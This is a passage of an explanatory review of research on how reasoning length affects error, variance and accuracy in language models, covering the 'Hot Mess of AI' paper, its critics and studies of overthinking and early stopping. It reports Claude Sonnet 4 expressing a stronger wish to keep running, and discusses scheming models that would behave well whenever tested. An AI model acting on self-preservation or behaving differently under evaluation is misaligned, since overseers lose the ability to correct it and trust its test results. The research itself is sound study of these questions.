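The effort experiments compared different settings, but runs also vary in length at a single setting. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that a larger share of the error in longer runs changes from run to run. Other researchers have found that longer runs are also less accurate. Most of this evidence suggests that long runs are a sign that the model is having trouble, and that length itself does little harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* became controversial mainly because it used its results to forecast how AI systems far more powerful than today's will fail.

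### Splitting an error in two

On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the researchers asked each model for the probability that each option was right. They scored each run by its cross-entropy error, −ln(p), where p is the probability the run gave to the right option. A run that gave the right option 90% has an error of 0.11, and a run that gave it 10% has an error of 2.30.

They then calculated a typical answer for each question. For each option, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the runs, which means multiplying n probabilities together and taking the nth root. They rescaled the results to add up to 1. Bias is the error of this typical answer, and variance is the average distance between it and the individual runs. If q is the typical answer and pᵣ is the answer from run r, then:

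bias = −ln q(right option)

variance = average over runs of Σ q(x) × ln[q(x) ÷ pᵣ(x)], where the sum covers every option x

average error = bias + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ average error

Suppose a question has two options, and a model assigns the right one a probability of 90% in its first run and 10% in its second. The average error is 1.20. The geometric mean of the two runs' probabilities is 0.3 for both options, so the typical answer is 50-50 and the bias is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Each run lies 0.51 from the typical answer, so the variance is 0.51. Error-incoherence is 0.51 ÷ 1.20, or 0.42. If both runs had assigned the right option 30%, the average error would still be 1.20, but all of it would be bias and error-incoherence would be 0.

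A run that gives the right option no chance has an infinite error under this formula. The researchers therefore added a tiny amount to every probability, which caps the error at about 28. That is still twelve times the error of a run that gives the right option a 10% chance, so a few confident wrong answers could dominate an average. The researchers also used the Brier score, which adds up squared differences and can't exceed 2, and found the same overall patterns.

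### A share can rise while the error falls

Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise steeply even as a model improves. For example, if a model commits to a single option each time it answers a two-option question, its error-incoherence on that question, measured with the Brier score, equals its accuracy.

| Runs that are right | Average error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
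|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A model whose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% makes a ninth as many errors but looks nine times as incoherent. Its few remaining mistakes differ from its usual answer, so nearly all of its error counts as variance.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its main objection on this property. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would almost never be wrong, yet its error-incoherence would be 0.999. A broken model that gives the same output to every input would score 0. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the nearly perfect model would be in a much better position, because any goal it pursued against its training would not persist from one run to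 the next.

That reply is about which kind of failure to fear. The ratio still doesn't measure reliability, so a customer comparing two models would first need to know each one's total error.

### What the researchers tested

Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025 through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

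| Task | What counted as right | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions | the correct option | 30 per question |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | the correct option | 30 per question, with 100 questions per subject |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | passing each of the project's tests | 30 per repair |
| Safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals | the answer labelled as desirable | 30 per question |

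For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt, with different example questions at the start, and ran each version three times. Some of the variance across these 30 runs therefore comes from sensitivity to the prompt, which is a different kind of instability from giving different answers to identical requests. The runs on software repairs and safety questions used the same prompt each time.

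### Questions that draw long chains

The researchers first sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and every kind of task. On GPQA, bias and variance both rose with length, but variance rose more steeply. For software repairs, the researchers measured length by the number of actions the agent took instead of its tokens, and found the same trend.

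They also removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models answer freely. With no correct option to measure against, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers spread. With a few exceptions, the spread was larger on questions where the models reasoned longer.

Question difficulty, rather than longer reasoning itself, could explain the more random errors. Human experts' difficulty labels for GPQA questions were a poor guide to reasoning length, which averaged about the same across the three hardest categories. But questions that one model reasoned about at length tended to produce long reasoning in the others too, even in models from different companies. Something about those questions makes models reason longer, and it could also make their answers vary more.

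Mistakes aren't always random. Models also repeat them, as o1 appears to have done on GPQA. Errors on the harder questions could have been mostly shared misconceptions, which would have lowered error-incoherence. The trend is therefore informative about hard questions, although a commenter on LessWrong called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that mistakes are random. The trend can't show what would happen if a model reasoned longer about an easy question.

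### Long and short runs on the same question

The better test compares the longer and shorter halves of each question's 30 runs. On GPQA, accuracy was nearly the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The result was similar for software repairs when the researchers split the runs by number of actions.

Errors can become more random while accuracy stays the same. For example, a model might answer two questions with two options each. In its short runs, it is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. In its long runs, it is right half the time on each. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence, on the Brier score, rises from 0 to 0.5. The difference is visible only to someone who asks a question more than once, because the short runs always give the same answer and the long runs often don't.

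Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question still leaves other explanations open. One reader of the paper suggested that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of how the question is built, even if the extra reasoning didn't affect the model's judgement. The GPQA runs also used ten prompt versions with different sets of examples. If some sets lead to longer reasoning, the longer and shorter halves differ in their mix of prompts as well as in length.

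Each half also has only about 15 runs, and the researchers found that their estimates stabilize at around 30, so the size of the gap is less certain. But the small number of runs affects both halves equally, so it probably can't explain why the longer half is consistently more erratic.

### The shortest of twenty

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had already found a large difference in accuracy between shorter and longer reasoning chains. They ran four open-weight models 20 times on each question and compared the run with the shortest chain, the run with the longest, and one picked at random. The mathematics figures are averages across three competitions with 30 problems each, and the science figures come from 198 GPQA questions.

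| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | Science: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

The longest chains scored worst in every comparison, but the evidence for choosing the shortest is weaker. Three of the four models gained less than six points on mathematics by taking the shortest chain instead of a random one, and R1-670B lost slightly on science. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones. Most of the difference between the shortest and longest chains therefore comes from the poor results of the very longest. These results already exclude runs that never finished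 their reasoning, many of which were stuck in loops.

This may also explain why Hägele and colleagues saw little difference in accuracy. They compared the longer half of the runs with the shorter half, and the longer half includes many runs only slightly above the median length. An accuracy problem confined to one run in 20 would barely change the average of 15 runs. The two teams also used different models, so their results need not match.

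Hassid and colleagues did not conclude that models should always reason less. They divided the mathematics questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. R1-32B's correct reasoning chains averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third and 14,400 on the hardest. Its wrong chains on the easiest third averaged 13,700, so a chain of 14,000 tokens suggests an error on an easy question but is normal for a correct answer on a hard one. On the hardest third of the science questions, correct chains were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models.

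The team used the finding to design a method for answering questions. The software starts several runs at once, waits for the first three to finish reasoning, stops the rest and takes a vote among those three. With five runs of R1-32B, this was more accurate and 33% faster than waiting for all five and voting. The method requires information about which runs finished first, but not access to the text of their reasoning.

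The researchers also tested whether short reasoning chains make better training material. They had QwQ-32B solve 1,000 problems ten times each, then trained separate copies of another 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, longest and randomly chosen solutions. The copy trained on short chains averaged 57.9% on mathematics, compared with 56.3% for random chains and 56.0% for long ones. Short chains were slightly better training examples, but this experiment did not test whether a given model would do better by stopping sooner.

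### Does the length do the damage?

A response can become long because it has already gone wrong. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found, like Hassid and colleagues, that the shorter ones were usually more likely to be correct. In the cases it examined, long responses typically began with an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach or overanalysing what the problem assumed, and the model rarely recovered however many tokens it used. The further it had followed a wrong line of reasoning, the more likely it was to fail.

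Word counts fit this account. In the experiments by Hassid and colleagues, R1-32B's wrong mathematics chains contained an average of 352 words that suggest hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively", while its correct chains contained 95. Wrong chains are longer and so have more room for such words, but for three of the four models the difference mostly remained among mathematics chains of similar length. Hägele and colleagues found that Qwen3 models' errors were more incoherent on MMLU questions where their chains used "wait" more densely, but found no clear relation on GPQA.

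In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by finding pairs of runs that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 mostly open-weight models many times on each question. They then paired a short chain with one from the same model that was at least 1.5 times as long, and kept the pair only if another model, shown the chains with all numbers masked, judged the reasoning equivalent.

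Without this matching, longer chains looked worse, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B. With the plan held fixed, the difference almost disappeared.

| Models, on 500 competition mathematics problems | Accuracy of longer run minus shorter run | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| 5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's chains | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
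| 5 models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

Wang and Reid also examined what the extra tokens contained. When longer runs did better, the extra tokens were more likely to include checks, such as substituting an answer back into the problem. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference for any model family.

This is good evidence that wordiness by itself does no harm. It is weaker evidence about overthinking, because the matching probably removes many of the runs in which a model abandoned one plan for another, which are the runs where extra reasoning could lead it to drop a good answer. The study also measured only accuracy, so long runs might still be more erratic than short ones even when the plan is the same.

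Shorter reasoning is not always better, even among runs on the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each run's length with the average length of the correct runs on the same question. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and fell for runs that were much shorter or much longer. The method may account for part of this peak, because if a question has only two correct runs, both must lie close to their own average, while wrong runs can fall anywhere.

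### Why a bigger budget has the opposite effect

Hägele and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning budgets, from low to medium to high for OpenAI's models and from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between long and short runs at the same setting.

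The two results are compatible if hitting a problem makes a run longer. Suppose that at low effort a straightforward run takes 2,000 tokens, a run that hits a problem takes 5,000, and three runs in ten hit a problem. At high effort, both kinds take twice as long, but the model uses the extra tokens to catch some of its mistakes, so only two runs in ten hit a problem. The longer runs are still the erratic ones at each setting, but the higher setting produces steadier answers overall, even though it lengthens every run. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest that better backtracking and error correction could be the explanation, but they couldn't test this because the companies don't publish how their reasoning budgets work.

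Kelly and colleagues found that answers were steadier at higher effort, which extends the budget result to models of late 2026. The split between long and short runs should also be easy to repeat on those models, since outsiders can see their token counts. The questions would need to be hard enough for the runs to disagree. Kelly and colleagues used elementary questions, on which GPT-6.2 Astra's runs nearly always agreed at its higher setting.

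### Averaging the runs

If variance is the problem, averaging several answers should help. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 runs, and compared ten separate groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from statistical theory, while bias stayed the same.

For example, suppose a single run has a bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 on the Brier score.

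| Runs averaged | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.206 | 0.03 |

The first few runs provide most of the benefit, and no number of runs can bring the error below 0.20. A majority vote, by contrast, can raise the error when the most common answer is wrong.

Averaging is also hard to apply to an agent, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and try again. Pooling thirty-two answers to a quiz question carries no such risk. Hägele and colleagues make this point too, and expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce variance similarly.

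### Bigger models and a toy optimiser

The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then tested Qwen3 models of several sizes. Larger models made fewer errors. Their errors were less incoherent on the groups with short reasoning chains but more incoherent on the group with the longest chains, because bias fell faster than variance there as the models grew.

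The LessWrong post objects that the paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly only in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three experimental settings. One was a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, humans, institutions and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The other used small networks trained from scratch. Neither measured a language model's answers, so for language models it is fair to say, as the researchers' blog now does, that the relationship is inconsistent.

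In the small networks, variance made up a larger share of the error as the number of steps grew. The researchers trained these networks to imitate steepest descent, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. They then started each network at 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps, each building on the last. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target before learning to reach it reliably.

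Since the experimenters fixed the number of steps, difficulty could not determine the length of a run. But the networks always produced their most likely output, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical. The experiment therefore measured variance between starting points, whereas the language-model experiments measured it between attempts at the same question. The networks also had no way to detect a mistake and start again. The experiment shows that small errors can accumulate over a long sequence, but not whether they would do so in the same way in a model that checks its work.

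### From quiz answers to goals

The paper's larger argument is that if errors on long tasks become mostly variance, future accidents with advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In an example from the authors' blog, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly specified training goals, which would produce consistent errors.

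The critical post's main reply is that bias can come from either a lack of ability or a bad intention. A model that always picks B on a chemistry question because it has learned the chemistry wrong has high bias but no hidden aim. A more serious problem is that a model scheming against its developers would have reason to behave well whenever they tested it, so its bias on a test could be low. Sohl-Dickstein says that scheming fits the framework as a bias-dominated failure, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true when the schemer acts on its plan, but the experiments include no such situations, so they can't show how likely those situations are.

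Sohl-Dickstein also defends the extrapolation. Measurements on small systems have often predicted the performance of much larger ones, and Sohl-Dickstein considers them a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. But the successful predictions come from smooth trends in overall error. The paper's results on model size don't form a single trend in the make-up of the error, so there is little to extrapolate from. The link with task length is more regular, but it comes from tests in which each answer is right or wrong.

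Randomness can also be deliberate. A good poker player varies its bluffs so that opponents can't predict them, and scoring each bluff against a single correct move would count this skill as error. Scoring the player's winnings instead would avoid the problem. The choice of target matters in the same way for any open-ended task, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target.

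### Different failures in one number

Another LessWrong writer distinguishes three ways a long run can fail, all of which add to variance. The model may lose track of an important instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may never look for information it could have found with one tool call. Or it may have everything it needs and still make a bad choice because of a gap in its training.

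To tell these causes of failure apart, the writer proposes that researchers rerun the failed cases, repeating the crucial instruction just before the decision. If the model then succeeds, it had lost track of the instruction. Researchers would rerun the remaining failures with a prompt to seek more information first. Failures that persist after both changes would count as bad choices. The writer predicts, but has not shown, that lost instructions account for most of the increase in randomness with longer reasoning. The cause matters because a developer could fix a lost instruction by repeating it, while averaging runs might only hide the problem.

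Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes another failure that the variance measure could miss. A model's answers might stay consistent and keep passing standard checks while they gradually drift away from the facts. This drift would appear as bias if the answers were scored against an up-to-date answer key, but an organisation that monitors only whether answers agree with each other would not notice it. Kinne founded a company with a patent-pending method for detecting such drift, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

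### What the new name changed

The conference version of Hägele and colleagues' abstract said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. Many readers took this to mean that the reasoning itself stops making sense, or that the model loses track of its goal. The revised version says that the models' failures become more incoherent, and replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The blog post now also explains that the measure is separate from the overall error rate and from how consistent the successful runs are. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original blog post, parts of which were "sloppy", but stood by the paper.

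The new term answers the complaint about vocabulary, though it could be more exact. One of the paper's authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" in reply to the critical post, and *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post on the same forum, welcomed the narrower label, which makes clear that the comparison is between runs. A model whose reasoning contradicts itself throughout but reaches the same wrong answer in every run has an error-incoherence of zero.

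Renaming the measure does not answer the objection about goals. Kinne, who wrote after the change, accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks but disputes that this shows "incoherence" or supports advice for organisations that use AI. The revised abstract still contains, word for word, the forecast of industrial accidents and less pursuit of misaligned goals.

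## Can a model think past a correct answer?

To check whether a model that ended with a wrong answer had the right one earlier, researchers stop its reasoning partway and ask for an answer. Comparing complete runs can't show this. Several studies from 2026 that used this method agree that models often keep reasoning long after they could have answered correctly. Their estimates of how often the extra reasoning does harm vary widely, partly because some of their methods count lucky guesses as right answers that the model later lost.

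### Stopping a chain partway

Suppose a model has written a reasoning chain of 8,000 tokens. A researcher cuts it after 256 tokens, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer. The researcher repeats this after 512 tokens, 768 tokens and so on, leaving the text before each cut unchanged. Sampling several answers at each cut and plotting the share that are correct gives an accuracy curve for that chain. Because every point comes from the same chain, and so the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain a fall in the curve.

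*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. Six open-weight models each wrote 16 reasoning chains per question for 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers cut the chains about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut.

A researcher can also let the model continue from the cut. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of a partial chain as its chance of leading to the right answer, and estimates it from the share of continuations that do. A companion measure, stability, is the share of continuations that reach the same final answer, right or wrong. If 90 of 100 continuations end in 42, the stability is 90%, but the potential is 90% only if 42 is correct. A chain can stabilize early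 around a wrong answer, although Iwase and colleagues found that right answers survived a restart more often than wrong ones.

Potential can drop sharply even in chains that reach the correct answer. Bachmann and colleagues found such drops in 18% of Qwen3-32B's correct chains on the 2024 AIME and 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. All of these chains recovered, so a drop partway through doesn't mean that the final answer will be wrong.

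Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that deciding whether to stop a chain of reasoning requires both the probability that an answer given now is right and the probability that the final answer will be. Two chains might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while an answer given now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. Software that predicts only whether a chain will end correctly can't distinguish between them.

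### Wasted tokens and lost answers

When a model reaches the right answer but keeps reasoning, *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) calls the overthinking verbose if the model still ends with that answer and harmful if it ends with a wrong one.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. The models could have skipped at most that share, since an answer can appear, change and come back. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a model would answer correctly if its reasoning were stopped at a given point from whether it would still do so if stopped at any later point.

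Guan and colleagues cut each reasoning chain at different points and found the earliest one where the model had the highest share of correct answers. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower by the end of the chain. The drop ranged from 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B to 13.4 points for a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning chains.

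| Test | Tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA, science | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME, harder competition mathematics | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

More excess reasoning was not associated with a greater loss of accuracy. Across all 24 combinations of model and test, the correlation between the two was −0.33, and the test with the most excess reasoning had the smallest loss. Most steps late in a chain left accuracy unchanged.

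Caldarella and colleagues report larger losses. They tested five models on questions about images and two on text questions, cutting each chain of reasoning at its line breaks. In one example, a model counted six bricks correctly, then wrongly decided that two were missing on one side and ended with five. The researchers had another model classify 4,842 chains in which a model had abandoned a right answer. It attributed most of the losses to misread images or faulty logic, and arithmetic slips were never the most common cause.

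The chance that a chain was still right fell to about 0.2 some 100 steps after it first produced a right answer. Very few chains last that long, since the average chain about an image was only around 17 steps, so the figure doesn't show that most chains lose their answers. The chains that do last that long are probably on questions that are hard for the model.

For the text models, the researchers compared normal accuracy with a score that counts a question as solved if the model was right at any cut. Qwen3's normal accuracy on GPQA was 55.8%, compared with 77.9% under the any-cut score. On the 2025 AIME, the two figures were 58.3% and 91.7%.

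### How luck can look like harm

A model that wavers between answers will sometimes be right when a researcher interrupts it. In the extreme case, a model guesses at random among four options at each of ten interruptions and again at the end. It has a 94% chance of being right at least once before the end and a 75% chance of being wrong at the end. About 71% of its chains would therefore count as harmful overthinking, and stopping each chain at its first right answer would raise accuracy from 25% to 96%. But the reasoning did no harm in any of these chains, because the model never knew the answer.

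Many of the right answers in *Thinking Past the Answer* came at the first cutoff, before the model had written any reasoning. Real models don't guess at random, but some of those answers must have been lucky, especially on multiple-choice questions.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation. They say random fluctuation should be worst on multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking occurred on 24% of solved open-answer questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice questions. This is evidence against blind guessing, but weaker evidence against wavering, because a model weighing three candidate answers to an open question may give each of them in turn when interrupted. Harder questions may also be more likely to have open answers.

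Sampling more answers at each cut reduces the problem because one lucky answer then has little effect. On AIME, two Qwen3 models lost 1.5 and 2.5 points by Guan and colleagues' measure, while the Qwen3 model in *Thinking Past the Answer* lost 33. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, though the studies also used different versions of the model and somewhat different questions.

Luck also affects the smaller figures. Suppose a model would be right half the time at every point in a chain, so further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 30 cuts and 16 answers at each, the highest-scoring cut would score about 75% on average. The chain would appear to lose 25 points by the end, and more than half its tokens would come after the "best" point.

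Guan and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the number of answers at each cut. The average loss was 11.1 points with four answers, 9.9 with eight, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. Extending that trend suggests that a loss of roughly seven points would remain with unlimited answers. But even a perfectly measured curve rises and falls as the model tries ideas and drops them. Picking the highest point afterwards makes the end look worse, even if the model's chance of answering correctly was as likely to rise as to fall at each step.

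### What happens after a right answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin took reasoning chains by a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 and asked for an answer every 512 tokens. Whenever a chain had a right answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they had the model continue four times from the first such point. To avoid choosing the best point in hindsight, they included this point regardless of how the original chain had ended. This gave them 379 starting points.

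Continuing to reason after reaching the right answer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and in only 13 did at least two lose it. In the 12 cases where the original chain had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% in the others. So models do sometimes think past a correct answer, but this one rarely did, and it tended to do so repeatedly on the same few problems.

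The 3.6-point figure also leaves out any benefit of continuing, because every starting point already had a right answer. Continuing from a wrong answer can only help, and a model partway through a chain isn't told whether its current answer is right.

The same study explains why many published accuracy curves fall at long budgets. Researchers often plot the accuracy of only the chains still running at each length, and chains on easy questions finish first. Suppose that 75 of 100 chains have the right answer at 2,000 tokens, and 50 of those 75 then finish. If the remaining 50 chains go from 25 right answers to 30 by 4,000 tokens, the plotted accuracy falls from 75% to 60% even though the answers improved.

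Zhou, Rong and Lin separated the two effects between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the plotted curve | Change within the same chains | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 points | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | −4.4 points | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | −9.3 points | +16.6 points | −25.9 points |

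They found the same pattern with other small models and on harder olympiad problems. When they raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the estimated change within chains was still positive, but too uncertain to rule out a small loss.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where Guan and colleagues also found little harm. On MATH-500, stopping every chain at its best point would have raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points in one study and 2.8 in the other. The large losses are on science and programming questions, where nobody has yet repeated the test with fresh continuations.

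### Stopping at the right moment

Finding the best stopping point requires knowing the correct answer. Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy their models could have reached with that knowledge. Stopping each chain at its own best point would have raised average accuracy from 72.3% to about 81%, while setting one token limit per question for all 16 chains would have raised it to only about 76%. A shared limit is less flexible, but it also can't be set to match the moments when individual chains happened to be right by luck, so 76% may be a fairer guide to what better stopping could achieve.

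Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that needs no answer key, stopping the model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. If the extra steps had mostly changed correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy should have risen.

*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering how models reason, tested how useful further reasoning is after a model has settled on an answer. On 387 questions, the researchers let a model think until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. They then compared ways to proceed from there.

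| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 13.7 points |
| End the reasoning and write an answer | 49.4% | 3.9 points |

Stopping did the most harm on questions where the settled answer was wrong, so the later reasoning was still correcting errors. The ten-point gap between the two rows also shows how much the result depends on how the model is asked for its answer. Forcing an answer leaves the model almost no room to work, so it can understate how well the model would do if it stopped by itself.

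Min and colleagues had more success by also looking for repetition in the reasoning. Their method, PUMA, uses a small model to compare each step with the one before it. When a step seems to add nothing new, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It stops the chain if the next repetitive step yields the same answer and the reasoning model is highly confident in it. A fallback handles chains stuck in a loop. PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy. A simpler rule that stopped when consecutive trial answers agreed cut Qwen3-30B's average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%.

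Early stopping is therefore useful mostly for reducing computation. Zhou, Rong and Lin applied 44 stopping rules to recorded reasoning chains from their smallest model, and none improved accuracy while saving tokens.

### Making a model go on

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether forcing models to keep reasoning harms their accuracy. It used three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning chains, and lengthened their chains by budget forcing, repeatedly adding the word "Wait". On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy first rose and then fell as its chains grew longer.

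| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy on GSM-8K |
|---|---|
| 385 (no "Wait" added) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

The researchers attribute both the rise and the fall to growing variance. They sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. By about 6,100 tokens, the entropy had risen from 0.23 to 2.79. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from little more than one possible answer to about 16 equally likely ones.

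Their explanation works like a dart player who aims to the left of the bullseye. A slightly shaky hand will hit the bullseye more often than a steady one, but a very shaky hand will miss nearly everything. In the mathematical version, answers follow a bell curve with spread s, centred at a distance d from the best answer, and the reward is another bell curve with width r:

average reward = exp[−d² ÷ 2(r² + s²)] ÷ √[2π(r² + s²)]

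If d is greater than r, the average reward peaks when s² = d² − r². For example, with d = 3 and r = 1, raising the spread s from 1 to 2.8 multiplies the average reward by 2.7, and raising s further to 10 cuts the reward by more than half. If the answers are already centred on the target, any extra spread lowers the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gain in accuracy is largely an illusion, because the model is only scattering its answers more widely. This is hard to believe for GSM-8K, where the answers are numbers and a random change will rarely hit the right one. The gain from 82.2% to 87.3% is about 67 more correct answers out of 1,320, and a simpler explanation is that the model caught some of its mistakes. Their explanation fits the later fall better, since accuracy dropped as the answers spread out. But the two changes happened together, so the experiment can't show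 that one caused the other.

Forced continuation is also a poor guide to what models do on their own. The longest chains in this experiment were about 40 times the model's natural length, and the model had been repeatedly kept from stopping. Its training data probably contained little text of that kind. An inserted "Wait" may also act as a hint that the answer is wrong, whereas a model that generates the word itself may be responding to a real problem.

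Zhou, Rong and Lin tested a stronger hint. At 90 points where their small model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, that admitted an error and named a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue freely, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as without the hint. One misleading interruption therefore had little lasting effect on accuracy, at least on these problems. Ghosal and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, interrupts the model every time it is about to finish.

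In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) both cut reasoning chains short and forced them to continue. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, models lose more correct answers than they gain. However, their figures are inconsistent. After 12,000 tokens, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right on 60 AIME problems. That should leave 55 fewer problems solved, but the accuracy they report falls by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

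### Why the evidence comes from open models

None of these experiments covers the current GPT, Claude or Gemini flagships, whose reasoning chains outsiders can't read or restart. The closest substitute is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model in Guan and colleagues' study. It had the least excess reasoning of their six models, with 41.1% of its tokens coming after the best point. Its average loss was 7.7 points.

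Most of the others are small models trained to imitate R1's reasoning chains, and they may be worse at stopping than a flagship model that learned to adjust its reasoning length. The companies could run the same tests on their own models. Outsiders can only compare whole answers at different effort settings, which can show a fall in accuracy but not whether the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

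## On which tasks does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

On most benchmarks, accuracy rises or holds steady when models reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions. They saw little decline on existing tests, including school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant facts, so they built most of their tasks themselves. Their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

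The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and tested nine 2025 models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three with open weights. The paper describes five patterns of failure. Claude models were distracted by irrelevant details. OpenAI's models mostly ignored those details but mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. Several models replaced sensible assumptions with weaker ones, and all of them lost focus during complicated deductions. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed a stronger wish to keep running.

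### Ordering a model to think, or letting it choose

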